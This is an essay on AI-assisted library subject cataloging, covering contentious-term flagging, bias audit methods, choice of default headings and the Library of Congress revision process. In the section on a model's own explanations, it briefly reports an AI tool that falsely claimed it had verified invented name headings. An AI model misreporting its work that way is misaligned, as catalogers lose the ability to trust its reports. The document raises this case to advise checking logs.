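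The program splits a description into words, separates German and Dutch compounds into their parts, and reduces each word to its dictionary form so that plurals match singulars. It then looks for exact matches with the list. A name filter discards matches that are part of a name, such as the Italian surname Sordo, which also means "deaf". If the list marks a term as ambiguous, a language model classifies its use as derogatory or not, based on the surrounding text and the list's explanation.

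About a quarter of the terms need that last step. "Race" can mean the disputed idea of human races or a competition, and without the model, every photograph of a bicycle race would get a warning.

145 people, including heritage professionals and members of the communities, tested the program by voting on more than 3,000 of its flags. The organizers settled the close votes. Precision in the table below is the share of flags that people judged correct.

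| Version of the program | Precision | Characters per second |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching only | 0.70 | 15,112 |
| With the name filter | 0.71 | 15,092 |
| With the language model | 0.86 | 787 |
| With both | 0.87 | 813 |

The language model accounts for nearly all of the improvement and nearly all of the delay. With the same model, precision was 0.98 for Italian and 0.97 for French but only 0.72 for Dutch, which has many ambiguous terms on its list and probably had less text in the model's training data. The model was a compressed version of Mixtral-8x7B that could run on a single graphics card. It is now very old, and a current model would probably do better.

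The test didn't measure recall. The researchers collected their test texts mainly by searching for terms already on the list, so they couldn't learn much about what the program missed. They also aimed for examples of every term instead of a typical sample, so precision in a real collection could be higher or lower than 0.87. Because the filters can only remove flags, they can't raise recall and may well reduce it. For example, a contentious word in the name of a club would go unflagged.

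Europeana, a website that brings together collections from more than 3,200 European institutions, now uses the program to highlight contentious terms on an item's page and display the explanations. The program has processed more than 7.9 million records and produced more than 77,000 annotations, or about one for every hundred records. Without a figure for recall, we can't tell whether contentious terms are rare in these records or the program misses many of them.

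A program that flags words in a description misses anything the description leaves out, so finding omissions takes a different sort of test. Participants complained that some records omitted LGBTQIA+ relationships and that others described a culture only from the outside. A caption that calls two lovers friends contains no word to flag. The program also could not discover that Kevin Kruse's *White Flight* has no heading for white flight.

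### Unread notes, false alarms and a disputed list

Many readers will ignore the explanations, as they ignore most notes on websites. An explanation beside the term is more likely to be read than a general notice, because readers see it when they see the term and it concerns only that term. It can also be useful if only staff read it. About 200 organizations prepare their records with MINT, a tool that can run the DE-BIAS program, and they decide what to do about the results.

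False alarms are a bigger problem. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues concentrated on precision because they feared that too many false alarms would make readers distrust the program and take real cases less seriously. At the test's 13% error rate, about 10,000 of the Europeana annotations would be wrong. DE-BIAS's *Bias types and patterns* (2024) recommends human oversight for such tools, but checking every annotation would be roughly 25 times as much work as the test, which took 145 people. Letting readers dispute a flag on the page would spread some of that work among them.

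The list is also a set of judgments. The German terms emphasize antisemitism and the Dutch ones colonialism, partly because the participants discussed those subjects, so the program catches different offenses depending on the language of the description. The project couldn't have every community review every term in every language. Lake and Nicholson's survey also found that members of one group can disagree about its name.

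This is a good reason to keep arguing about the list, and the project makes that easier than most projects do. It publishes its entries with sources and a history of changes, so someone who disagrees can see the reasoning. By contrast, the Library of Congress never fully explained why it refused the heading "White flight".

Libraries could write similar notes for subject headings. On the record for Tomas Cole's *Possessed Landscapes*, a library might add a note beside "Ethnoscience" to explain that LCSH uses this heading for Indigenous knowledge systems and that some catalogers find it marginalizing. Readers would learn more about the judgment from that note than from any code in field 883. The library would still have to choose which headings deserve a note, and a fair note would give the reason for the official term as well as the objection to it.

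### A model's own explanation

A model can easily write an explanation for every heading it assigns, but the explanation may be false. Bryant and Dortmund describe a case in which a cataloging team gave an AI tool a guide to an archival collection and asked for personal names in their official form. The tool returned headings such as "Bukowski, Charles, 1920-1994", with a statement that it had verified them. The official heading is just "Bukowski, Charles". The longer version looked right because many official headings include dates.

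A stated reason is still useful as a claim that someone can check. If a model cites a chapter to justify a heading, the cataloger can read that chapter. ChatGPT's explanations, for example, exposed weak DEI labels and a double standard between similar grants.

A plausible reason for a label doesn't establish why the model chose it. The model may have picked a heading because similar books had it, and then found a chapter to justify it. The reason also doesn't show whether the model would have treated a book about another group the same way. To find out, someone has to run the model on both books.

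The software's log is better evidence than the model's account for anything that happens outside the model, such as a search of the official list. A cataloger could have checked the log to see whether the tool ever looked up Bukowski. OCLC's AI feature provides similar evidence. According to OCLC's *WorldShare Record Manager release notes September 2025* (2025), suggested headings come with a link to the WorldCat record behind them, so a cataloger can see where a heading came from before accepting it. A library could also store that record's number in field 883 for anyone who later questions the heading.

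## Testing an AI labeling system for bias

A library has to run an audit, a planned test for systematic differences or omissions, to find out whether a model treats books about different groups alike. Four tests would cover most of the failures described so far, and none requires access to the model's internals. The library prepares some records, runs them through the system with its usual prompt, vocabulary and software, and counts the results.

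### Matched records

In a matched test, the auditor copies a description, changes one attribute and compares the labels. The two grants for veterans that Judge McMahon discussed came close to this, but their descriptions differed in more than the group they named. An auditor could take the description about Chinese American veterans, replace "Chinese American" with "Irish American" or "Korean American", and ask the system each time whether the program relates to DEI.

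The result is a difference between two rates:

difference = (A records with the label / all A records) − (B records with the label / all B records)

Suppose the auditor does this with 200 descriptions, and the model answers "yes" for 120 of the Chinese American versions and 70 of the Irish American ones. The rates are 60% and 35%, a difference of 25 percentage points.

A test that swaps one group for another should leave out records where the swap makes no sense. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how models prioritize emergency patients, swapped each patient's gender and first name but left out 22 cases, such as pregnancies, where the swap was medically implausible. A library would likewise leave out a history of the Chinese Exclusion Act. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) warns that a model asked to write the altered records may add stereotyped or unrealistic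 details, so a person should read them.

LCSH itself can cause a difference. *Behind the LRTS Curtain* (Fernandez and Scott, 2026) summarizes a study in which Sungmin Park and Yuji Tosaka found that 91.4% of the gendered LCSH headings for classes of people are feminine. A model that follows the rules will therefore often give a book about women in a profession a heading with no male counterpart. If the auditor runs the test once with LCSH and once with free keywords, a gap that appears only with LCSH probably comes from the vocabulary.

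*When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (2026) points out that a matched design doesn't by itself establish fairness in the causal sense. Changing "Chinese" to "Irish" also changes the history a reader would expect the program to cover, and the model may be responding to that change.

The largest matched test in a library setting examined reference answers, so its method can be used to test labels, but its results aren't evidence about them. In *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services*, Wang, Bradley and colleagues (2025) had six models answer emails signed with names meant to suggest a sex and one of six racial or ethnic groups. They collected about 2,500 replies from each model (1,976 from Gemini) and trained simple programs to guess the sender's group from the words of the reply. If a model treated everyone alike, the programs should have guessed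 the racial or ethnic group correctly one time in six, or 16.7%.

The only statistically significant result for race was 18.6%, for Llama 3.1, and no single word explained it. Wang and colleagues concluded there was no compelling evidence of a difference by race or ethnicity. They did find a difference by sex, again only in Llama 3.1, which used "dear" in 66.2% of its replies to women and 48.4% to men.

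However, the names were a weak signal of race. The researchers chose first names by sex alone, and a surname could represent a group that few people with that name belong to, so a John Wang could be one of the White senders. If a model can't infer the group from the name, it can't treat that group differently. An audit of headings would largely avoid this problem because book descriptions usually name the group. Wang, Clark and Peña (2026), in *Equitable Intelligence in Practice*, got similar results when they added public libraries and used three open models. They call equal wording only a first screen because two replies that sound alike can differ in accuracy or depth.

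### Disputed terms

To test a disputed term, the auditor writes several descriptions of the same book. One uses the withdrawn term ("illegal aliens"), one uses the current headings ("noncitizens" and "illegal immigration"), and one uses the term the Dartmouth students wanted ("undocumented immigrants"). A fourth avoids all of these and mentions people living in a country without permission. The auditor then measures the share of results that contain each term.

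If the model returns "Illegal aliens" even for the last description, it is probably relying on old records. If it returns the heading only when the description contains the phrase, it is copying its input, and the library will end up with whatever wording publishers use. A system that always returns the current headings is following LCSH, which is a success only if the library wants it to. The set should also include undisputed changes, such as the end of form subdivisions, because a model that misses those just as often is simply out of date.

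The same test can check whether a model follows a definition the library gives it. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, gave models the categories for sorting political texts but switched the definitions around, so that the definition of a march, for example, might appear under the label "rally". With news reports of protests, Mistral-7B followed the new definitions 10.75% of the time and kept to the original meanings of the labels 55.8% of the time. With sentences from party platforms, which had 49 categories, the figures were 3.24% and 30.25%. (Most of the other answers fitted neither.)

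Fine-tuning on human-labeled texts increased agreement with the original meanings in all six combinations of model and dataset, by between 4.6 and 29.4 percentage points, and reliably improved adherence to the new definitions in only one. Worked examples that matched the new definitions helped much more. The two fine-tuned models were small and are now old. A stronger model might do better, or might reasonably treat a new definition as a typing error. Still, the results suggest that when a library revises a scope note, it should also give the model example records that use the heading in its new sense.

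An auditor could try this with "DEI" by defining it as only hiring policies and training courses. If the model still answers "yes" for the film about the Colfax Massacre, it is using a different definition from the one it was given.

### Missing topics

A matched test can't detect a topic that the system omits for every group. To test for that, the auditor needs books whose main subject has no heading, such as Kevin Kruse's *White Flight* or a history of redlining. The auditor can find such books through the rejected proposals that Bailund and colleagues collected.

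Before seeing the system's labels, two readers list each book's main topics in their own words. The omission rate is the share of those topics that no label expresses. If the readers list 120 topics for 50 books and the labels miss 30, the rate is 25%. The auditor also counts how often the system reported finding no suitable heading. A system that misses 30 topics and reports 25 of them is much safer than one that misses 20 and reports none, because a cataloger can act on a reported gap.

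A second set of books, on topics that do have headings, distinguishes omissions by the model from gaps in the vocabulary. MEDLINE's failure to use the heading "Intersex Persons" would show up in this set.

People have to make the list of topics because omissions are hard to find automatically. In *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias*, Havens, Terras and colleagues (2025) trained programs on gendered and biased language that five people had marked in 11,888 descriptions from the University of Edinburgh's archival catalog. The programs reached an F1 of 0.83 to 0.84 for stereotypes but only 0.66 to 0.68 for omissions, although they had more than twice as many omissions to learn from. One example describes a portrait of Laurencin, Apollinaire, and "Picasso and his mistress". The word "mistress" hints that someone has left out a name, but many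 omissions come with no such clue.

The labels in this study mark bias in a description rather than what an item is about. When ten of the university's heritage staff reviewed some examples, one asked why "housekeeping" wasn't marked as an occupation. The scheme counted only job titles as occupations, so it repeated the neglect of women's work that it was meant to expose.

### Repeated runs

The same model can give different answers to the same question, even at settings meant to prevent this. An auditor should therefore start by running the same records through the system several times and noting how often the labels change. The auditor should then change one thing at a time, such as the wording of the prompt, the language of the description or the version of the model.

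If 4% of records get different labels when the same prompt is rerun and 5% do when it is reworded, the wording has little effect. If rewording changes the labels on 30% of records, the effect is large, and the auditor should check whether the changes are concentrated in books about one group. The rewording should be neutral, because reversing a question, as the American Library Association did with school books, is bound to change the answer. To test the effect of language, the auditor translates a description and checks whether the English headings stay the same.

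*Are AI Models Getting Better at Cataloging?* (Han, 2026) is the only one of these audits that tested general-purpose chatbots on catalog records. Han gave ChatGPT, Copilot, DeepSeek and Gemini images of seven items, with four versions of the prompt, and repeated the test eight months later, after the companies had updated all four models. The later records were more accurate and complete, and the models more often marked information as missing instead of inventing it, but subject headings remained a weakness.

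The detailed prompt worked better than the simple one in the first round but not in the second, when the simple prompt sometimes gave better results. A prompt tested with one version of a model may therefore not suit the next, so a library should repeat its audit after each update. Han tested accuracy, not bias, and used only seven items, including one non-English book, which is too few to compare groups or languages.

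Comparing two models can reveal biases that nobody thought to look for. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (Thelwall, 2026) compared the quality scores that GPT-OSS-120B and Gemma 3 27B gave to 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals, then looked for words that were unusually common in articles where the scores diverged. GPT-OSS gave relatively high scores to research on viruses, and Gemma to research on machine learning. Each model also favored different topics depending on whether it was given the abstract or the full text.

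Thelwall concluded that at least one of the models must be biased, because they can't both match the same correct scores. There was no way to tell which without scores from experts. This study also audited scoring, so only its method applies to labeling. A library could collect the books that two models label differently and look for words that are unusually common in their descriptions. But differences between labels would be weaker evidence of bias, since one model might use broader headings than the other, and both sets of headings could be defensible.

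### How many records are enough

Two rates will nearly always differ slightly by chance, and rare failures need large samples. To compare rates p₁ and p₂, an auditor needs roughly this many records in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if there were no real difference, the test would still find one 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five.

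Suppose a system gives a withdrawn heading to 1% of the books about one group and 3% of the books about another. Then:

n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0291) / 0.0004 ≈ 765

With 765 books per group, the auditor would expect about 8 bad headings in one group and 23 in the other. With 50 per group, there would probably be one or two in total, too few to show a difference between the groups. Larger differences can be found with far fewer books, and 59 per group are enough to tell a 10% rate of bad headings from a 30% rate.

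The formula assumes that the records are independent, so ten versions of one description don't count as ten records. *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* treats messages from the same source as a cluster for this reason. Matched pairs usually need somewhat fewer records than the formula gives, because comparing a description with its own copy removes some of the noise. An auditor who makes twenty comparisons at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm. Wang and colleagues made many comparisons, so they used a stricter threshold of 0.28%.

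Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. *Disentangling Algorithmic Bias from Archival Artifacts* (Singh, Bhatia and Joshi, 2026) used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out any difference big enough to matter. The study covered 743 works from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, 534 by men and 209 by women. Two image models scored how well each picture matched phrases such as "an important masterpiece of fine art" or "a minor, forgettable work of art".

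The scores did not differ significantly by the artist's gender, even after allowing for medium, century and the shape of the picture. The equivalence test ruled out a gap of a quarter of a standard deviation or more. Still, Singh and colleagues don't claim that the models are fair. The variables they controlled for together explained less than 2% of the variation in scores, and they call the measure coarse and insensitive.

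They also left out 618 works because they couldn't determine the artist's gender, and they expect some of these to be unsigned work by women. They describe about 70% of the 618 as textiles, ceramics and woodwork, which is hard to reconcile with their breakdown of the full collection, where the category for such objects contains only 115. The study is about how models value art, so only its methods apply to labeling. A library could check how sensitive its own test is by planting a bias, for instance by telling the model to withhold a heading from one group's books, and seeing whether the test detects it.

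Testers also need to report the results for each group separately, because an overall score can hide failures in a small group. Suppose a system labels 10,000 books, of which 200 are about Indigenous communities. If its labels are right for 96% of the other 9,800 and half of the 200, its overall accuracy is 95.1%. If it got all 200 wrong, its overall accuracy would still be 94.1%.

### Choosing the standard

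An auditor can use matched records and repeated runs to find differences in labeling without a set of correct labels. To decide which label is right, the auditor needs a standard, and the three obvious ones lead to different answers.

A library's old records are the cheapest benchmark for an AI labeling system. Comparing the system's labels with them can show whether it continues the library's past practice, which matters to readers who rely on consistent headings, but not whether that practice was fair. Gavali, Sebastian and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Level Bias Taxonomy for Historical Image Retrieval*, examined 62,519 records of photographs from the German Colonial Society and its successors. The records identify an individual in 22.0% of the photographs whose subjects are classed as European and 3.5% of those whose subjects are classed as African. The 3.5% includes entries such as "2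 plantation workers", which name no one. A system that left Africans unnamed would therefore match these records very well.

The answer also depends on whose old records the auditor uses. *Algorithms in the Stacks* (Walsh, Franklin Rey and colleagues, 2025) compares the LCSH headings at Seattle Public Library with the book trade's BISAC codes. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, the LCSH headings include African Americans and slavery, while the BISAC codes name only kinds of fiction. For Alison Bechdel's memoir *Fun Home*, BISAC has an LGBTQ+ category and the LCSH headings have no equivalent. An audit based on either list would miss what one of these books is about.

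Expert panels can recognize a good heading that no earlier cataloger used, which is why the German National Library's system did better when specialists judged it than when it was scored by F1. Experts can also tell whether a heading follows the rules. But experts who use the same vocabulary may all miss the same problems with it, and they often disagree about bias. For the five people who marked the Edinburgh descriptions, agreement on stereotypes and omissions averaged an F1 of only 0.43.

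The trained programs scored 0.75 to 0.76 on the same task, but this doesn't mean they made better judgments than people. They were scored against an answer key that combined all five people's marks and kept nearly everything any of them had marked. The programs had learned to predict that pooled list, including its disagreements.

Affected communities are the best judges of whether a term is insulting and whether a description leaves out something important to them. Lake and Nicholson argue that librarians who revise headings don't always understand these nuances, and that little research has asked the people concerned. Authors can judge too, because they know what their books were meant to be about, though not necessarily what readers will use them for. For *Typology of creator objections to subject cataloguing of their works*, Bullard interviewed creators, including those of works about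 Indigenous peoples, about the headings libraries had given their works. Both authors and communities would need to learn the rules of LCSH to judge whether a heading is valid.

Current members of a community can also disagree with past members about what the community should be called. One of the Edinburgh staff had cataloged the papers of someone who used the term "Highland traveler", and a current member of the community asked the archive to replace it with "Gypsy Roma Traveler". The archivist wondered whether the decision belonged to the current community or to "the person whose own voice it is". Auditors can't settle that question, but they can record whose term they used as the standard.

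A library can use more than one standard. It could use old records to test consistency, ask catalogers to check the rules and list missing topics, and ask community reviewers to judge disputed terms. It would still have to decide how to divide people into groups. Walsh and colleagues surveyed 99 public librarians and interviewed 14 about the automated "diversity audits" that book suppliers sell. Many found the audits convenient, but the tools often reduced complex identities to standard categories, ignored local needs and didn't fully disclose their methods. They also rely heavily on existing subject headings, so a book with the wrong headings can be counted in the wrong category.

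### Publishing disagreement

Suppose ten reviewers consider whether "Ethnoscience" is an acceptable heading for *Possessed Landscapes*, and six say yes. A majority vote would record only "yes". If the four who object are the only Indigenous reviewers, that record omits the audit's most useful finding, which is that the Indigenous reviewers disagreed with everyone else.

Averaging the answers to 60% is slightly better, because it shows that people disagreed, but it doesn't show who disagreed. The library could instead publish the count for each group of reviewers, along with their reasons. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) describes a growing body of research that favors publishing labels without merging them. Tang does this for library records by showing which of the three catalogs used each heading.

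Unmerged answers also make it possible to score how closely a model matches the spread of people's answers. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes competitions that do this with measures such as the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the two spreads. Suppose 60% of reviewers find "Ethnoscience" acceptable, and one model gives it a 95% chance of being acceptable while another gives it 55%. An ordinary test would mark both models correct because they agree with the majority. But the first model's distance from the reviewers is |0.95 − 0.60| + |0.05 − 0.40| = 0.70, while the second's is only 0.10. The second model would be more useful for deciding which headings to send to a person.

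Reviewers sometimes disagree because one of them has made an error. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) distinguishes cases with several valid answers from those in which someone misread the instructions or lost concentration. A reviewer who rejects "Ethnoscience" because they think it means the study of ethnic groups has made a mistake that the scope note could correct. The library should ask reviewers for their reasons and let them revise their answers before it publishes the counts. It should also get their consent to publish, because when only two or three reviewers come from a small community, readers may be able to work out who said what.

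## Choosing a default term and revising it

Publishing a divided vote on "Ethnoscience" shows readers that the reviewers disagreed, but *Possessed Landscapes* still needs a heading in the catalog. A model that labels ten thousand books overnight also has to give each one a heading. Both the catalog and the model need a default, the term used when nobody specifies another, and the library needs a way to change that default when it proves wrong or becomes outdated.

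### Five possible defaults

Most defaults are harmless. The Library of Congress explains LCSH to the public with the example of soda pop, which some authors call soda or a soft drink, and none of these terms will offend anyone. Terms for people, events and policies cause more trouble. A library can use the official term, the most common term, the least loaded term, the term used by the people it describes, or several side by side.

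A library that follows an official list can tell anyone who complains where a term came from and whom to ask for a change. Its records match other libraries' records, and its staff can't add their own politics. But readers don't see the official source. Kate Ray, a cataloging assistant at the public library in Lawrence, Kansas, told American Libraries, the American Library Association's magazine, that readers assume the library itself chose the terms in its catalog, and even that its staff are judging them. Her library added "undocumented immigrants" beside the official heading "illegal aliens" in early 2019 and removed the official heading that fall.

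The official source also answers to Congress. In July 2020, Library of Congress spokesman Bill Ryan told the magazine that the Library "must comply with the policies of Congress" and that lawmakers had directed it to keep the heading in line with federal law. A library that uses LCSH as its default also accepts that constraint.

The argument for using the most common term is that a catalog exists to help people find things, and most people search with that term. A library can measure usage from search logs or recent books, so the choice depends less on anyone's taste. For example, the Library of Congress' *Tentative Monthly List 05 LCSH (May 2025)* (2025) includes a proposal to rename "African American History Month" as "Black History Month", which is probably what most readers would type. But under this rule a small group can't override the name everyone else uses for it, and "cripples"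 was once an ordinary English word for disabled people. A model may also have learned which terms were common over the past century instead of which are common now.

The best reason to choose the least loaded term is that readers of every opinion share a catalog. With a mild term, the cataloger also doesn't have to establish anyone's motive. The American standard for controlled vocabularies, which Bailund and colleagues quote, recommends neutral terms and gives "developing nations" as an improvement on "underdeveloped countries". Many people now object to "developing" too, because it implies that every country is moving in the same direction.

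A mild word can also be inaccurate. Until 2021, LCSH used "Evacuation and relocation" for the wartime imprisonment of Japanese Americans. People evacuate a place because it is dangerous, but the US government forced these families out of their homes and held them in camps. Bailund and colleagues report that the Library changed fifteen headings of this kind to "Forced removal and internment". Catalogers had proposed "incarceration" for three of the groups, including Japanese Americans, but the Library substituted the milder "internment". Strictly, internment means detaining enemy foreigners in wartime, and most of the Japanese Americans in the camps were US citizens.

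People are affected by the terms used to describe them, and they usually know the connotations better than a cataloger does. In its guidance on terms for demographic groups, the Library emphasizes how people identify themselves. Members of a group may disagree about a term, as the survey on "Latinx" showed. A library can manage that disagreement, but choosing a term is harder when a group's name for itself is part of an argument.

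In 2024 the Library considered a proposal to replace "Trans-exclusionary radical feminism" with "Gender-critical feminism", on the grounds that the existing heading was a slur. The feminists concerned, who argue that biological sex should determine who counts as a woman, generally prefer the proposed name. Their opponents think it disguises hostility to transgender people. Bailund and colleagues would normally give priority to sources from the people described, but here they call the preferred name obfuscatory. They distinguish between groups that society has marginalized for existing and groups that hold opinions about how others should behave. That distinction is sensible in most cases, but here each side says the other is doing the harm, so the principle of self-naming works only after someone has decided which side needs protection.

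Displaying several terms lets readers search for whichever they know and makes the default less important, but catalogs still need a default. One term has to come first on the screen, and software that groups search results by subject needs a single name for each group. The University of Colorado Boulder displayed both "illegal aliens" and "undocumented immigrants". Sol López, who helped make the change, told American Libraries that she would rather not see the offensive term at all, but that the university's membership in cooperative cataloging programs obliged it to follow their guidelines.

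The best principle for choosing a default term depends on what the heading names. For a place or an organization, the official name is usually good enough, provided it covers the same thing as the heading (which "Gulf of America" did not). For a group of people, the group's own name is the best starting point unless its members are evenly divided over the name. For an event or a policy, accuracy matters more than mildness, which favors "Forced removal" over "Evacuation". A political movement may need both its own term and its critics' term on the record. The library should always write down which principle it used, so that a later cataloger can tell whether the reason still holds.

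### Neutrality and equity

Librarians have argued for decades about whether they should be neutral. James LaRue, a former director of the American Library Association's Office for Intellectual Freedom, describes neutrality as not denying anyone a shared resource "just because we don't like the way they think", and he wants everyone to have a say. Michael Dudley, who connects neutrality with pluralism, asks librarians to welcome all users equally and apply their procedures consistently. The argument for neutrality is that a public library belongs to people who will never agree. If the staff use it to promote their own idea of justice, people who disagree have a reason to distrust the library, even if the idea is right.

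Catalogers from the United States, Canada and Britain wrote the Cataloging Ethics Steering Committee's *Cataloguing Code of Ethics* (2021), with advice from colleagues elsewhere. The code recognizes that "neither cataloguing nor cataloguers are neutral" and finds racism and colonialism in cataloging standards past and present. One of its ten statements accepts that consistent standards help people find things, but adds that all standards are biased and that catalogers should approach them critically rather than abandon them. Others commit catalogers to take responsibility for their decisions and to work with the communities they serve.

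Bailund and colleagues argue that if a vocabulary already favors some groups, declining to take sides keeps it that way. They use Robert Jensen's image of a moving train, which carries passengers along even if they sit still. They want the Library to judge headings by their likely benefit or harm to the people affected. They cite a 2024 survey of Canadian academic librarians in which 54% disagreed that neutrality was compatible with other library values, and 58% disagreed that it was ethical to be neutral.

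Pluralists and supporters of equity disagree less about actual headings than their arguments suggest. LaRue and Dudley are concerned with how a library treats people, while the Library of Congress's rule H 204 is about words. A pluralist could easily support a heading for "White flight", because readers of all opinions look for books on it and because refusing it after accepting "Amenity migration" would be inconsistent. The two groups would probably disagree about "Gender-critical feminism". A pluralist might ask whether LCSH lets other movements choose their names, whereas a supporter of equity would ask whom the heading harms.

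Bailund and colleagues are right that the Library has never defined "neutral", but it would have to define "equity" too, and whoever was running the Library would write the definition. They see this danger in H 1922, a late-2024 instruction sheet that defines offensive words to include those that denigrate people for their political or social views. They warn that any movement could use it to silence critics. A rule against harm could be used the same way.

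### What AI developers tell their models

AI companies have their own policies on loaded terms. Anthropic uses a long statement of values, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), in training Claude. *Claude's Constitution* asks the model to "adopt neutral terminology over politically loaded terminology where possible" and to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Companies that build products on Claude may change these defaults within the document's other limits, and Claude should generally go along.

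OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the commentator Mowshowitz, lists "Assume an objective point of view" among the rules in the February 2025 version that users can override. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dated October 29, 2026, describes a version reorganized around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, so the approach to contested topics has probably not changed much. OpenAI has promised never to intentionally compromise objectivity through the standing instructions it gives models in its own products, such as ChatGPT. That promise does not cover instructions that a library software company writes for its own product.

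The US government, a large customer, has also set conditions. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", an order that tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. One is truth-seeking, which includes accuracy and admitting uncertainty. The other is ideological neutrality, under which developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. A vendor can comply by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions. The order gives DEI as its example of an ideological dogma, so it introduces neutrality by presenting one side's beliefs as the problem. It covers executive agencies, including the National Library of Medicine, but not the Library of Congress, which is part of the legislative branch.

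These policies have little effect on the wording of headings when a library supplies the vocabulary. Suppose a library tells Claude to use only LCSH for a book about people living in the United States without permission. LCSH includes "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration". If Claude followed its default and used the milder "Unauthorized immigration", the heading would be invalid. Anthropic lets the library override that default, and the federal order's exception for user-prompted judgments has the same effect.

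But a vocabulary still leaves the model to decide which permitted headings fit, whether to add another, and how to word a summary, and the developer's training can influence those choices. A model that strongly tends to avoid loaded subjects might give Kevin Kruse's *White Flight* the heading "Migration, Internal" and leave out "Race relations". Both headings are authorized, so checking the record against LCSH wouldn't reveal the omission.

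The developer's policy matters most when nobody supplies a list or a definition, as when Justin Fox asked ChatGPT about DEI. Even then, an instruction to prefer neutral terms doesn't settle the choice when the two available names are "Trans-exclusionary radical feminism" and "Gender-critical feminism". Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, but they acknowledge that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot. Those advantages matter a great deal in a catalog, because a model that looked for the fairest term separately for each book could put books on one subject under four headings. The library should therefore choose the term itself and write it into the instructions.

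### From proposal to decision

Until the second half of the twentieth century, only Library of Congress catalogers could propose changes to the Library of Congress Subject Headings (LCSH). Since about 1993, other institutions have been able to submit proposals through the Subject Authority Cooperative Program. GPO's *Subject Cataloging* (2021) explains that the Government Publishing Office, which catalogs federal documents, also submits proposals. Members of the public can email suggestions.

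One recent proposal would split the heading "Lynx" into "Canada lynx" and "Eurasian lynx". According to the Library, a cataloger with such a proposal first searches LCSH to confirm that no existing heading fits, then looks for evidence of what people call the topic. The book being cataloged is seldom enough evidence, so the cataloger may also consult statutes for a legal topic or an encyclopedia of science for a scientific one. The cataloger then drafts the new entries, with cross-references, broader terms and sources, and submits them.

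The Library's policy specialists publish the proposals on a monthly Tentative List, with a warning not to use the headings yet. Catalogers, lawmakers and members of the public can comment by email. The Library describes the comment period as about a month, though Violet Fox puts it at three weeks. Comments on the lynx proposal stayed open until March 23, 2026. The specialists then weigh the evidence and the comments. Accepted proposals go on an Approved List, with any changes the staff made, and the reasons for refusing the others go in the Summary of Decisions.

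This procedure is decent because it requires evidence, gives notice and puts reasons on the record, but the reasons aren't always good. When the Library rejected "Gender-critical feminism", it cited over 300 emails demanding the rejection. The number of emails reflects how well one side had organized, and another campaign could produce as many for the opposite result. A language model can now write 300 different emails in minutes, so the Library would do better to answer the arguments than to count the emails.

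The Library's outline of the procedure includes no appeal. Catalogers can only resubmit a failed proposal, and white privilege took three attempts. The wording of some refusals suggests that the answer might change. In 2025 the Library turned down "Sexual minority high school students", saying that "at this time" it was not desirable to qualify headings for that age group by sexual orientation or gender identity. It suggested using terms from another vocabulary, such as the Homosaurus. Bailund and colleagues suspect that the Library was deferring to the Trump administration. The phrase "at this time" does suggest that circumstances mattered more than any rule, but the Library did not specify which circumstances.

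Bailund and colleagues want the Library to reopen its monthly editorial meetings to outsiders and to create an advisory group with real power over decisions. If many institutions shared responsibility for LCSH, a single government would find it harder to order a change. But the group would slow decisions down, and Congress would still control the Library's budget. A reasonable compromise would be to let the staff decide routine headings and refer only contested ones to the group.

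### Renames, splits and merges

Once the Library approves a change, somebody has to apply it to existing records. This is easy if the new heading means exactly what the old one did. Every book under "African American History Month" belongs under "Black History Month", so a program can make the replacement without anyone looking at the books. In Aleph, an older library system, a change to a heading's official entry can pass automatically to linked records, according to Ex Libris' *Changing subject headings using batch global change (p_manage_21)*. Where that link is missing, staff retrieve the records that contain the old phrase and change them in a batch.

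Splitting a heading requires new information. A book under the old heading "Lynx" might be about the Canadian species, the Eurasian one, or both, so somebody has to look at the book, or at least a good description of it, to find out which.

A rename is easy to make and to undo. A merge is also easy to make, but it can be very hard to undo because it discards information. A program could put both species back under one heading in seconds, but if the library then changed its mind, it would have to split the heading again. A government that disliked a category could order libraries to merge it into a broader one, and a later government could not restore it just by reversing the order unless the libraries had kept the old headings.

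Replacing "Illegal aliens" falls somewhere in between. A program could add both "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration" to every old record, and the result would be roughly right. But some books, such as a study of border policing, might need only "Illegal immigration".

In 2020 the Library refused to change "Juvenile delinquents" to "Juvenile prisoners" because of this difficulty, writing that it would be "practically impossible to examine the entire file". If the file held 10,000 records and a cataloger needed five minutes for each, checking them for this one heading would take 833 hours, or about five months of full-time work for one person.

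### When relabeling becomes cheap

A language model could do a first pass through those 10,000 records overnight. Even if sorting each record cost ten times as much as a heading check in Miller's program, sorting them all would cost about $200. Catalogers could then check a random sample of 500 results in 42 hours. The Library had a good reason to leave "Juvenile delinquents" alone in 2020, but that reason is much weaker now.

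Many older records contain little more than a title and an author. If a model can't read the book itself, it can't tell from a title like "Juvenile Delinquents in Ohio" whether the young people in the book were in prison. The library has to scan the book or send someone to the shelf to check. Until it does, it would be better to leave the old heading in place and mark the record as unresolved than to let the model guess.

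Labor also used to slow down bad changes. Ordinary software could already replace one phrase with another, so the change from "Mexico, Gulf of" to "America, Gulf of" didn't need AI. But AI can make changes that depend on the contents of each item. A government could once have ordered a special heading for every book that "promotes gender ideology", but no cataloging department could have carried out the order across millions of books. A model could, and DOGE's review of the humanities grants suggests that officials might not wait to check the results.

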